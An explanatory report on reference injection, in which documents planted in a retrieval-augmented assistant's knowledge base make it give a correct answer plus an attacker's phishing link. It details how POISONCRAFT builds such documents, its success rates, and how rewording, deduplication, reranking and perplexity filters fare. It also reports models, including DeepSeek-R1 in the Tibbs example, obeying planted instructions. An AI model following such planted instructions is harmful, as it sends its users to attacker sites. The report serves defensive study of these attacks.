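# Planted links in correct AI answers: how they get there, why people trust them and what stops them

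## How an assistant comes to answer with a link

Reference injection is an attack on AI assistants, which use a large language model (a program trained to continue text) to answer questions in ordinary language. The attacker places a document where the assistant will find it. The assistant then answers a question correctly but adds a web address or recommendation that the attacker chose. The address may lead to a fake login page, a malicious download or a product someone wants to sell.

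Suppose an employee has forgotten the password for her company's VPN, the encrypted connection that lets staff reach the internal network from home. She asks the company assistant how to reset it. The assistant correctly tells her to open the account portal, choose the reset option and confirm on her phone. It then tells her to visit a "help page" if she needs more detail. The steps come from the IT department's guide, but the address of the help page comes from a page that an attacker planted in the company wiki. The attacker also runs the help page, which looks like the company's login screen and records whatever she types.

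### Retrieval-augmented generation

A language model on its own could not have given her those steps. Its training text stops at some date and never included the company's IT guide, and when a model lacks a fact, it often makes up a plausible one. Developers address this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the assistant fetches documents and then writes its answer from them. *Confundo* (2026), a paper on attacks against such systems, lists company knowledge assistants, customer service, legal and medical decision support, and financial analysis among the uses of RAG. A RAG system has three parts: a knowledge base (the collection of documents), a retriever that picks documents from it, and the language model.

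Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe how a system usually prepares its documents before anyone asks a question. It cuts each document into chunks, turns every chunk into a vector and stores the vectors in a database. A vector here is a long list of numbers. A smaller neural network, the encoder, computes these lists so that texts with similar meanings get similar ones.

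When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and the retriever scores every stored text against it. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, write the step as

R(q, D) = Top-k { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) }

where q is the question, D the knowledge base, E the encoder and σ a similarity score. The retriever returns the k documents with the highest scores, the "top k". A common choice for σ is the dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results.

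With vectors of only two numbers, the VPN case might look like this. The question is (0.8, 0.6) and the IT guide is (0.6, 0.8), so the guide scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The attacker's wiki page, at (0.96, 0.28), scores about 0.94. The travel expenses policy, at (0, 1), scores 0.6, and the canteen menu, at (−0.6, 0.8), scores 0. If k is 2, the retriever passes the guide and the attacker's page to the model. The score doesn't depend on who wrote a text or whether the IT department approved it, so a planted document, meaning one that an attacker has put where the retriever can find it, is ranked only by how close its meaning is to the question's. Some systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the fetched texts, which makes it harder for a planted document to rank highly.

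In the last step, the software combines the question, the fetched texts and the operator's standing instructions into a single input, and the model writes the answer as a continuation of it. Because both documents are in that input, the employee receives one fluent reply, with the first sentences based on the guide and the last one on the planted page.

AI search works in much the same way, except that the documents come from the live web.

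### Where the link appears

A link can appear in more than one place in a response. *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) examined seven AI search products, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot, and divided a typical response into three parts: a list of all the pages the system accessed, which the user usually has to click to open; the answer itself; and citations after individual paragraphs or items, which name the page behind each. At the time of testing, Copilot showed the answer and the cited pages but no full list.

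An attacker needs different things to get a link into each position. A website appears in the list of accessed pages if the system fetched it. A citation after a paragraph also ties the site to a particular claim. An address appears in the text of the answer only if the model writes it. On the open web, the system can fetch the attacker's own site, so that site may appear in all three positions. In the VPN case, the system fetches a page in the company wiki, so a citation would lead to the wiki, and the outside address reaches the employee through the text of the answer. She may not see the address, since chat products can put a hyperlink behind ordinary words.

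### Text to read and instructions to follow

A planted document can influence the answer in two ways. It can present the help page as a fact, which the model then repeats like any other fact in the knowledge base. Or it can contain an instruction to mention the page. This second method is indirect prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in content the model reads, and the model may follow them as if the user had given them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues showed that a third party could attack it remotely. For example, text on a web page could steer the Bing Chat sidebar even when the person viewing the page couldn't see the text. They also warned that assistants might come to present phishing sites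 as trusted ones.

Confusion between data and commands is an old problem in computing. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the telephone network once carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tones could operate the switches. AT&T fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel, a design that became standard in the 1980s. Similarly, attackers could once type database commands into a web form and have the database run them, until programmers began to pass user input in a form that the database engine can never interpret as a command.

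Language models have no such repair yet. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why the database comparison misleads. A database processes commands and data separately, and a fix can enforce that separation. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far. In his example, a recruitment system scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to approve it. Training the model to prioritise the operator's instructions, or marking the CV as data, makes this less likely to work, but David C doubts that anything will prevent it altogether.

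Developers label the parts of the input to separate the operator's instructions, the user's messages and outside material, and they train the model to rank them in that order. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether several models keep to these labels internally. They put identical passages of web text under different labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then gave the models text that sounded like a user but was labelled as outside material. In three of the models, the classifier still assigned an average probability of 79 to 88 percent to its being user text, so the style of the text outweighed the label. This confusion also mattered for behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an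 agent leak data, the attack succeeded in 2 percent of cases where the measured confusion was lowest and in 70 percent where it was highest.

Other researchers measure the same weakness by testing how models behave. The protocol in *ASIDE* (2025), a paper on building the separation between instructions and data into the model's architecture, uses 9,160 pairs of an instruction and a text to work on. The tester adds an unrelated instruction to each pair, once alongside the original instruction and once inside the text. A model scores well if it follows the added instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second.

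*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes an everyday version of this test. Howard gave two assistants, Claude and Codex, a five-question algebra quiz and asked for worked answers. One version of the file also contained a sixth problem, invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts from it. Both assistants solved the five printed problems correctly, noticed that something about the document was odd, and solved the sixth anyway. As with the employee's VPN question, the planted text added to the work the user had asked for without damaging it.

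Models vary widely in how often these attacks succeed against them. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection against agents, an AI judge counted an average of 19.6 percent of attack runs as compromised. The rate was 41.9 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.4 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, although Haiku also completed far fewer of its legitimate tasks under attack (52.6 percent, against 75.0 percent when not attacked). Both are small models. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1, a larger one, as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of such injections. But OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) likens prompt injection to scams on the web and considers it unlikely that anyone will ever fully solve it.

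### Correct answers and false ones

Research on planted documents first aimed to make answers false. The best-known example is *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer to it, for instance that Tim Cook is the chief executive of OpenAI, and plants texts that lead the assistant to give that answer. The retriever must fetch each text for the question, and the model must give the wrong answer once it has the text, so *PoisonedRAG* builds each text from two parts, one for each condition.

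Zou and colleagues tested the attack on 100 factual questions from each of three public datasets, with knowledge bases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. For each question, the attacker planted five texts and the retriever fetched five. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the assistant gave the attacker's answer to 97 percent of the questions from Natural Questions, 99 percent from HotpotQA and 91 percent from MS-MARCO. Without the attack, it had answered 70, 80 and 83 percent correctly. They also tried replacing the false knowledge with a plain instruction to give the wrong answer, which worked for 62, 93 and 71 percent of the questions.

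Such access is not far-fetched. Zou and colleagues mention edits to Wikipedia, fake news sites and, for a company's private documents, an insider.

These numbers are too old to apply to current products. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that existing poisoning methods lose much of their effect when a system splits documents into chunks and reranks what it retrieves, though it also presents a new method that works better under both conditions. *Architecture Matters* (2026) reviews the work that followed PoisonedRAG, including attacks that need only one planted text per question and a comparison of 13 attacks in which systems built on Claude resisted markedly better than others.

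Reference injection keeps the two conditions but changes the goal from the attacker's false answer, as in PoisonedRAG, to a correct answer that also contains the planted link. *POISONCRAFT* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sets out this aim for attacks on wikis, company portals and forums. The steps the employee received in the VPN case work, whereas the older method would have produced wrong steps that failed when the employee tried them.

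The correct answer is an essential part of the definition, because an attacker can also deliver a link without one. *UniC-RAG* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack whose example output tells the user that they have reached an access limit and should visit a website for more information, so the user gets a malicious link and no answer. The standard categories do not quite fit reference injection. Tran and colleagues sort attacks on RAG by whether they damage accuracy, privacy or fairness, and define a targeted accuracy attack as one that induces an incorrect output. The employee's answer is accurate, and the harmful link comes in the sentence after it.

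There is some evidence that models accept this kind of addition more readily than an open hijacking. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of injections that stay close to the user's task. In one example, a user wants a public announcement for a workshop, and the injected text leads the assistant to write an accurate announcement that also gives away the organiser's private phone number. The paper compares harmful goals of this kind with a baseline of fixed attack goals, on seven models and with three attempts per task. On language tasks, the goals close to the user's task had a higher success rate on every model, by 1.7 to 17.3 percentage points. For Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was specially trained to resist prompt injection, the rate rose from 3.2 to 18.4 percent. The benchmark covers many kinds of harm and does not single out planted links. Its attack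 generator also had an acceptable answer and the surrounding documents to work from, which is more than someone editing a wiki from outside would normally have.

### Invented links and paid placement

An unwanted link can also get into a good answer without an attacker, because a language model sometimes makes up web addresses, including those of login pages, just as it makes up facts. Whoever runs the assistant can often tell an invented link from a planted one by searching the fetched documents for the address, since a planted link will usually be there.

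Paid placement is harder to distinguish from reference injection by looking at the answer. The company that runs the assistant has agreed to show a link or a product, usually for money, and may or may not label it as advertising. An injection could produce the same sentence. Greshake and colleagues listed undisclosed adverts among the possible results of planted instructions, and Zou and colleagues mention answers that favour one brand over its competitors. A seller who plants a document so that the assistant recommends his product in an otherwise correct answer is carrying out reference injection, but if he pays the operator for the same recommendation, it is advertising, even when the operator doesn't disclose the payment.

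## How planted documents put a link into correct answers

In the VPN case, the attacker guessed that employees would ask about passwords and wrote a wiki page on the subject. POISONCRAFT, an attack that Shao and colleagues published in May 2025, doesn't depend on such a guess. The attacker plants a large batch of documents and tries to get one web address into the answers to whatever people ask. The tests cover several thousand questions and measure how often the retriever fetched a planted document and how often the address then appeared in the answer.

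### What the attacker knows and wants

The attacker can add documents to the knowledge base but cannot read, change or delete the ones already there. The attacker doesn't see users' questions, cannot add anything to them, and has no access to the language model's inner workings.

The attacker has a full copy of the retriever, including the encoder and the similarity score. This is possible because anyone can download many of the encoders in common use. However, success fell steeply when Shao and colleagues tried documents tuned to one retriever on another.

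The attacker also has a set of sample questions that resemble the real ones. In the experiments the resemblance was very close, because Shao and colleagues used a random 20 percent of each test set as the attacker's sample (690 questions from Natural Questions and 1,481 from HotpotQA) and ran the attack on the other 80 percent. The attacker therefore started with an accurate picture of what people ask about and how they phrase it. Shao and colleagues describe POISONCRAFT as needing no knowledge of users' questions or topics, but that is true only of individual questions. Someone attacking the wiki of a company they have never worked for would have to make up the sample.

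The attacker's goal, as a formula, is to choose the set of planted documents P that maximises

(1/|S|) · Σ 1[ w* ∈ F(q, R(q, D ∪ P)) ], summed over all q in S, subject to |P| ≤ p · n

Here S is the set of sample questions, D the knowledge base with its n original documents, R the retriever, F the language model and w* the attacker's address. The expression in square brackets is 1 if the address appears in the answer and 0 if it doesn't, so the whole sum is the output success rate on the sample questions. The budget p limits how many documents the attacker may plant, and in the main tests it was 0.5 percent of the knowledge base.

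Shao and colleagues write that the answer should also be truthful and fit the question, but the formula has no term for either. A set of planted documents that made the assistant reply with only the address would score just as well.

### The three parts of a planted document

The attacker cannot optimise the formula directly because they cannot look inside the language model. In POISONCRAFT, a person instead writes the part that influences the model, and a program optimises the part that influences the retriever. Each planted document consists of three pieces of text in a row.

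The opening sentence is a request to the model to include the address in its answer, along with whatever the other documents contain, as if this were a service to the user. It makes no false claim about the subject of the question, so it doesn't contradict the genuine documents. Shao and colleagues wanted to avoid an explicit instruction, which a model's safeguards might catch, but their sentence is still worded as an order. They put it first so that the model processes it even when the input is long.

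Each document then contains the words that occur most often in the sample questions. These words are the same in every document and make it broadly resemble a question.

The last part is a string of tokens, meaningless to a human reader, that a search program chooses to bring the document's vector closer to those of a group of sample questions. The program computes the document's average similarity to the questions, replaces one token with another that raises the average, and repeats. In the two-number example from the VPN case, this would be like starting with a text at (0, 1), which scores 0.6 against the question, and changing it token by token until it reaches (0.96, 0.28) and scores 0.94.

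No single document can be close to questions about both football and tax law. Shao and colleagues therefore sorted the sample questions into 14 topics and divided the planted documents among the topics in proportion to the number of questions in each. For Natural Questions, that is roughly 1,900 documents for history and culture and 155 for medicine and health.

In tests on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, removing the common words lowered retrieval success by 3.1 percentage points on average and output success by 3.0. Removing the optimised string made the attack fail. Retrieval success never exceeded 0.07 percent, and the address did not appear in any answer.

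On its own, a planted sentence recommending a website does nothing in a large knowledge base, because it doesn't resemble anybody's question and the retriever doesn't fetch it. Among 2.7 million texts there will always be five, or twenty, that are closer to the question. Geng and colleagues found the same when they planted plain instructions, with nothing added to attract the retriever, in four knowledge bases. The retriever fetched none of them for any of the 500 questions they asked of each knowledge base. In the VPN case, the attacker's page needed no optimised string because it was about resetting passwords, which the employee had asked about.

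Shao and colleagues never removed or reworded the opening sentence, so the experiment doesn't show how much depends on its wording.

### How often the link appeared

Both datasets use Wikipedia articles as their knowledge base. Many HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one article. Shao and colleagues used two retrievers, Contriever and SimCSE, and two language models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o-mini is a small OpenAI model from 2024. DeepSeek-R1 is from January 2025 and writes out its reasoning before it answers. Both language models are well behind current ones.

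The table gives the results in rounded percentages. The last two columns show the pass-on rate, which is output success divided by retrieval success. The model has no other source for a made-up address, so this rate measures how often it passed the link on once the retriever had fetched a planted document.

| Questions | Retriever | Top k | Retrieval success | Output success, GPT-4o-mini | Output success, DeepSeek-R1 | Pass-on rate, GPT-4o-mini | Pass-on rate, DeepSeek-R1 |
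|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Contriever | 5 | 38 | 32 | 38 | 85 | 100 |
| | | 10 | 47 | 32 | 47 | 68 | 99 |
| | | 20 | 57 | 31 | 56 | 55 | 98 |
| | SimCSE | 5 | 17 | 15 | 16 | 88 | 94 |
| | | 10 | 23 | 18 | 22 | 77 | 95 |
| | | 20 | 30 | 19 | 29 | 61 | 95 |
| HotpotQA | Contriever | 5 | 98 | 96 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| | | 10 | 98 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| | | 20 | 98 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
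| | SimCSE | 5 | 71 | 68 | 70 | 97 | 99 |
| | | 10 | 80 | 71 | 79 | 88 | 98 |
| | | 20 | 89 | 71 | 86 | 81 | 96 |

When Contriever fetched five documents per question for GPT-4o-mini, the address appeared in 31.88 percent of the answers on Natural Questions and 96.41 percent on HotpotQA. Almost all of this gap comes from the retriever, which fetched a planted document for 37.65 percent of the questions in Natural Questions and 97.57 percent in HotpotQA. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of questions in Natural Questions, which makes a sample of them a poorer guide to the rest.

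Other results support this. One of the simpler attacks they ran for comparison put a sample question next to an instruction, with no optimisation. Such a document was among Contriever's top 5 results for 2.21 percent of the test questions in Natural Questions and 75.03 percent in HotpotQA. In an even clearer example, Geng and colleagues used the PoisonedRAG method to write 100 texts, each for one of 500 questions. If each text had been retrieved for its own question and no other, retrieval success would have been 20 percent. It was 16.4 percent on Natural Questions and 69.2 percent on HotpotQA, where a text written for one question was often retrieved for others.

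HotpotQA with Contriever is thus an unusually easy target, and the 96 percent is a poor guide to how often the attack would work on an assistant that gets varied questions. The results on Natural Questions, between 15 and 56 percent, are probably a better guide. However, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIRAGE* that the short factual questions in both datasets do not reflect the long, dense documents in working systems. They test their own attack on other material, including biomedical and financial questions.

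Within Natural Questions, the attack worked best on questions about music, sports, entertainment and gaming, and worst on questions about science, economics and literature. Shao and colleagues suspect this is because questions on popular subjects share more words with the planted documents, but they did not test that explanation.

The older attacks did badly under these conditions. Zou and colleagues had used PoisonedRAG to produce false answers on Natural Questions, with a 97 percent success rate when the attacker knew the exact question. Shao and colleagues adapted it to plant a link and gave it the sample questions to work from. This version put the link into 0.91 percent of answers when the system used Contriever to retrieve the top 5 results and GPT-4o-mini to answer. An adapted version of corpus poisoning, an earlier attack that also optimises a string of tokens, reached 6.39 percent,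 even though this attacker had partial access to the knowledge base.

Small differences between these figures deserve little weight. A few of the retrieval rates for the older attacks differ between GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They should be the same because the retriever finishes before the language model starts.

Four invented addresses, one of them a near-misspelling of Google, worked about equally well. *ImportSnare* (2025), a paper on coding assistants, describes a similarly flexible attack in which planted documents lead the assistant to name a malicious software package. The attacker can wait to upload the package until it is clear that the documents work.

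Shao and colleagues also tried three defences (rewording the question, deleting duplicate documents and reranking), and each left most of the attack intact.

### From the fetched document to the link

Once a planted document had reached the models, DeepSeek-R1 passed on its link more often than GPT-4o-mini when the retriever fetched twenty documents. With Contriever on Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 85 percent with five documents (31.88/37.65) to 55 percent with twenty (31.12/56.88), while DeepSeek-R1's was still 98 percent with twenty.

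Operators who fetch more documents per question may put the link into more answers, depending on the model. With DeepSeek-R1, fetching twenty documents instead of five raised the share of answers with the link from 38 to 56 percent. With GPT-4o-mini, that share stayed at about 32 percent, even though the share of questions for which the retriever returned a planted document rose by 19 percentage points.

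Shao and colleagues think the extra documents distract GPT-4o-mini from the planted one. But the length of the input may not be the cause. A list of twenty documents can include planted ones that ranked sixth or lower, which a list of five would leave out. GPT-4o-mini may ignore these because they match the question poorly, and still follow planted documents that match it well.

In tests on HotpotQA by Geng and colleagues, the retriever fetched a planted text for 99.6 percent of questions at all three document counts. Even so, GPT-4o's output success fell from 83.8 percent with five documents to 76.0 percent with twenty, and Llama-2-13B's fell from 72.8 to 54.8 percent. More documents do seem to distract some models, but GPT-4o-mini showed no such fall (84.8, 87.0 and 86.0 percent). This favours the second explanation, but only indirectly, because the planted text was different (it told users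 they had hit an access limit) and the retriever may have fetched several planted texts at once when it returned more documents.

On HotpotQA with Contriever, GPT-4o-mini's pass-on rate stayed at 99 percent no matter how many documents it received. This may also be because it received several planted texts at once, but Shao and colleagues do not report how many of the fetched documents were planted.

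The older attacks had much lower pass-on rates. With GPT-4o-mini, Contriever and five documents on Natural Questions, the rate was 85 percent for POISONCRAFT, 44 percent for corpus poisoning, 21 percent for the simple instruction and 16 percent for PoisonedRAG. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to their opening sentence, which asks the model to combine the link with the other documents. This is plausible, and it fits Gong and colleagues' finding that injected goals close to the user's task succeed more often. But the attacks also differ in how well their documents match the questions, and a model may trust a better match more. An experiment that varied only the opening sentence would show whether it explains the difference.

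Models have also followed planted documents that replace the whole answer, which is a larger change than adding a link. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested a single planted document, meant to make the assistant give one fixed reply to any question, on 11 models and 11 datasets. It worked nearly every time for most combinations of model and dataset. The paper concludes that retrieval is the real obstacle for an attacker and that nearly any model will follow a malicious text once the retriever has fetched it. DeepSeek-R1's results agree with this, but GPT-4o-mini's 55 percent shows that it does not always hold. The large differences between models in other prompt injection tests suggest that current models could fall well outside this range.

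### Who played Tibbs?

Shao and colleagues follow one question from Natural Questions, "Who played Tibbs on *In the Heat of the Night*?", through the whole system. Contriever retrieved a planted document for it. After the sentence about the address, the document was a jumble of unconnected words, including several from the question and some general film and television terms. Nothing in it was about Tibbs, but it shared enough words with the question to rank among the closest matches in a knowledge base of 2.7 million texts.

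GPT-4o-mini answered that Howard Rollins played the part, which is correct for the television series. It also directed the user to the attacker's web address for more information, although the question only needed a name as an answer.

DeepSeek-R1 gave the same name and web address, and its reasoning is also available. Shao and colleagues present it in five steps. The reasoning first restates the question. It then finds in the genuine documents that Rollins played Tibbs and last appeared in 1994. Third, it adds details such as his absence during the third season, which the writers explained by sending Tibbs to work for the FBI. Fourth, it identifies an instruction in one of the documents to recommend a website. Finally, it treats the instruction as a helpful suggestion and concludes that the answer should include the link.

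So the model recognised the text as an instruction but did not check who had given it or whether that person had any right to. This resembles the role confusion that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell measured, in which models treated outside material as if the user had written it.

Shao and colleagues also suggest that explicit reasoning makes a model more vulnerable, because the planted instruction becomes one more step in its reasoning. Their evidence is thin. It consists of one example and a comparison of two models from different companies, which differ in much more than whether they write out their reasoning. The five steps also read like the researchers' summary, and a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable account of why it produced its answer. A fair test would compare one model with its reasoning switched on and off.

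### How many documents the attack needs

At 0.5 percent, the planted documents number about 13,400 for Natural Questions, which has 2,681,468 texts, and about 26,200 for HotpotQA, though Shao and colleagues describe the number as small.

The Natural Questions test had 2,762 questions and nearly five planted documents per question, while the HotpotQA test had 4.4 per question. Zou and colleagues planted five per question, so POISONCRAFT's attacker plants about as many documents as theirs but needs to know less. Success rose markedly as Shao and colleagues increased the share of planted documents from 0.1 to 0.9 percent, and levelled off only after that.

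It would be hard to add 13,400 half-gibberish documents to Wikipedia unnoticed. For a company wiki with 10,000 pages, 0.5 percent is 50 pages, which one employee account could add in an afternoon. But Shao and colleagues did not test a small knowledge base, so it isn't clear that 50 would be enough. A smaller knowledge base has fewer genuine documents that could outrank the planted ones, which helps the attacker, but 50 documents can resemble far fewer kinds of question than 13,400 can.

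An attacker who knows the questions in advance can plant far fewer texts. Geng and colleagues planted 100 texts against 500 known questions, or one for every five. When the system fetched five documents, the attacker's link appeared in 82.2 percent of answers on Natural Questions. With 100 texts planted in a knowledge base of 47.8 million Wikipedia passages, it appeared in 68.2 percent. At a rate of 0.5 percent of the knowledge base, POISONCRAFT would have planted almost 240,000 texts there.

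Chen and colleagues reduced the number of planted documents to one, and their attacker can't see the users' questions, the retriever or the model. The attacker takes a public document, such as a news article or a medical guideline, uses a program to generate questions that different kinds of reader would ask about it, and works those questions into a rewritten version that reads naturally. The attacker wants the assistant to give false answers about the facts in that document, so the result doesn't apply directly to planted links. But it suggests that POISONCRAFT needs so many documents mainly because it targets every question at once. The attacker in the VPN case targets one subject, so may need only one page.

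### Whether the answers stay correct

Shao and colleagues state that the attack leaves the facts in the answer intact and does not reduce its quality, but their experiments don't measure this. They report only the rates of retrieval success and output success, and the appendix adds no accuracy figures. The claim rests on how they designed the planted documents and on the Tibbs example.

These two measures come from work on attacks that aim to produce false answers. A single output rate is enough there because every successful attack produces a wrong answer. For a planted link, the rate measures only how often the link appears, not whether the answer is correct.

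The key measure for reference injection is the share of answers that are correct and also contain the link. If L is the share with the link and C is the share that are correct, the share with both lies between L + C − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of L and C. Suppose an assistant answers 70 percent of Natural Questions correctly, as PaLM 2 did without any attack in tests by Zou and colleagues, and 32 percent of its answers contain the link. Then the share with both could be anything from 2 to 32 percent. To narrow this range, someone has to check the answers with links one by one.

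There are good reasons to expect the upper end. The planted documents make no claims about the subject of the question, so the model has no false statement to choose over a true one, and the opening sentence explicitly leaves room for the other documents. The upper end is not certain, though, because each planted document takes a genuine one's place on the list. If the planted ones push out the passage with the answer, the model has to rely on what it learned in training. That may well include who played Tibbs, but it won't include how a particular company resets its VPN passwords, so the same attack might prevent more correct answers in a workplace than it does on Wikipedia questions. That would also hurt the attacker, since an employee who gets useless instructions has less reason to trust the link that follows them.

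A later benchmark of instructions hidden in web content, *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), comes closer to measuring this. It reports how often the model follows the instructions and, separately, the share of questions the model can still answer. These separate averages don't show whether the model's answers were good when it followed a planted instruction.

In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) re-ran a version of POISONCRAFT and did report accuracy. They made five planted documents for each of 100 questions from three datasets and tried six models, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-5. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the right phrase. Average accuracy was between 94.7 and 95.7 percent, depending on the dataset. However, they measured this with their filter switched on. The filter removed 98 or 99 percent of the planted documents before they reached the model, so high accuracy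 was to be expected.

With the filter on, 99 percent of GPT-5's answers to Natural Questions were correct and 13 percent contained what the attacker wanted. These add up to 112 percent, so at least 12 percent of the answers must have contained both, which is the combination that reference injection aims for. The other 17 pairs of figures for POISONCRAFT add up to 100 percent or less, and four of them to exactly 100, as they would if the attack had succeeded only where the answer was wrong. Jiao and colleagues also define success for all their attacks as an incorrect phrase in the answer, which doesn't suit an attack that plants a link. They were studying their filter, so they had no need to count correct answers that contained links. Running the same test with the filter off, and checking each answer for both correctness and the planted link, would give that count.

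## Why accuracy tests and document filters miss the link

Operators usually check an assistant by asking it a fixed set of questions and marking the answers. Attacks that aim for false answers show up clearly in such a test. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks on RAG systems. On 100 questions from Natural Questions, the tested system's accuracy fell from 82 percent to between 1 and 33 percent under the seven attacks that aim for a particular false answer.

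A planted link should not cause such a fall in accuracy. GPT-4o-mini correctly named Howard Rollins as the actor who played Tibbs, then added the attacker's web address. A marking program that searches for the right name would accept that answer. Accuracy might still dip because planted documents replace genuine ones, but a dip of a few points has many possible causes.

Users are unlikely to complain either. The employee who asked about her VPN password got steps that worked, so she has no reason to report the answer to the IT department.

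Some defences compare information from different sources. Zhang and colleagues tested one called RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each fetched document separately and then combines the answers by their keywords. When attackers planted instructions to give a false answer, RobustRAG cut their success rate from 94 to 28 percent. It works because the false document contradicts the others. The Tibbs case has no such contradiction, because the genuine documents name Rollins and the planted one contains nothing about the part.

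Answering from each document separately could still remove a link by accident. If only one document in five produces an answer with the link, a program that keeps only what most answers share will drop the link. But POISONCRAFT plants nearly five documents per test question, so the program may retrieve several of them together. The outcome also depends on how the program combines the answers. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) grouped answers with similar meanings and chose the largest group, which reduced a false-answer attack's success from 57.5 to 38.2 percent but took five times as long. "Howard Rollins" with a link and "Howard Rollins" without one could easily end up in the same group. Neither Qian nor Zhang and colleagues tested their defences on planted links.

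### Three defences against POISONCRAFT

Shao and colleagues did test defences on planted links. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the link when the retriever fetched five documents. The figures without a defence are for GPT-4o-mini.

| Questions | Retriever | No defence | Questions reworded | Exact duplicates removed | Documents reranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Contriever | 31.88 | 33.19 | 31.88 | 25.14 |
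| Natural Questions | SimCSE | 15.21 | 11.79 | 15.21 | 14.51 |
| HotpotQA | Contriever | 96.41 | 96.41 | 96.41 | 94.41 |

For the rewording test, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each question and the system searched with one of them, picked at random. With Contriever on Natural Questions, the link then appeared slightly more often, but the difference of about 36 answers out of 2,762 probably means little. Shao and colleagues say the defence failed because their planted documents match a broad range of questions and don't depend on the wording of any one. That can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues found that rewording also hardly hurt attacks that copy one exact question (success fell from 94 to 93 percent). A reworded question keeps its meaning, so its vector still lies close to that of the document that matched the original. With SimCSE, which is more sensitive to wording,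 the defence removed about a fifth of the links on both sets of questions (on HotpotQA, output success fell from 68.36 to 54.59 percent).

Removing duplicates changed nothing. The program computed a hash of each text, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character changes, and deleted texts with identical hashes. POISONCRAFT's documents share their opening sentence and their common words, but their optimised strings differ, so no two hashes match.

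A looser comparison might do much better. In *CleanBase*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) link documents that are close in meaning and flag cliques, groups in which every document resembles every other. They report accurate detection across several datasets and prompt injection attacks. The method looks well suited to detecting POISONCRAFT, which uses thousands of documents built on one pattern. But it would miss the single wiki page in the VPN case, which forms no clique, and it might well flag a company's own templated pages.

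Reranking had the largest effect with Contriever. The reranker scored the five fetched documents against the question, and the system kept the best three. This removed about a fifth of the links on Natural Questions and very few on HotpotQA. As Shao and colleagues point out, a reranker scores relevance and can't detect that a text contains an order to the language model. It can also only choose among the documents it receives, so if three of the five are planted, the system will keep at least one of them.

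Qian's results suggest that reranking helps more when combined with other measures. Reranking alone lowered the success rate of his false-answer attack from 57.5 to 46.8 percent. The rate fell to 41.5 percent when the system also searched by keyword, and to 25.6 percent when it also generated a separate answer for each document, at six times the response time. But attackers can prepare for a reranker: when Qian optimised the planted text for the reranker's score as well, success against reranking alone rose back to 51.2 percent.

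Zhang and colleagues found that adding more genuine text was a simpler remedy for false answers. With five extra correct texts per question, the success rate of planted instructions fell from 94 to 16 percent. Some of this reduction should carry over to links, because the extra texts push planted texts off the list. Any reduction that depends on the model weighing correct evidence against false claims would not carry over, because the link doesn't contradict anything. The added texts also began with the exact question, so they matched it more closely than most company documents would.

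### Filters for odd wording

Shao and colleagues didn't test a check for unnatural phrasing, which seems the most likely to catch their documents because most of a POISONCRAFT document is a jumble of unconnected words. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) notes that effective planted documents may be easy to spot when their phrasing is unnatural or repetitive.

The usual measure of odd wording is perplexity. A language model goes through the text and estimates, at each word, how probable that word was given the ones before it. For a text of n words,

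perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

If the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 30, the perplexity would be 30. Ordinary prose has a lower perplexity than gibberish.

Qian measured this for three attacks and for genuine passages from Natural Questions, and set a filter to flag everything above 50. Qian also used GPT-4 as a second filter and had ten people with a research background in language processing rate how suspicious 150 documents of each kind seemed.

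| Text | Perplexity | Flagged by perplexity (%) | Flagged by GPT-4 (%) | Flagged by people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus poisoning (optimised tokens) | 847.2 | 94.2 | 89.3 | 83.3 |
| PoisonedRAG | 412.6 | 78.6 | 71.4 | 56.7 |
| *SilentRetrieval* (fluent) | 32.4 | 8.7 | 14.2 | 14.7 |
| Genuine passages | 28.4 | under 5 | not reported | 7.3 |

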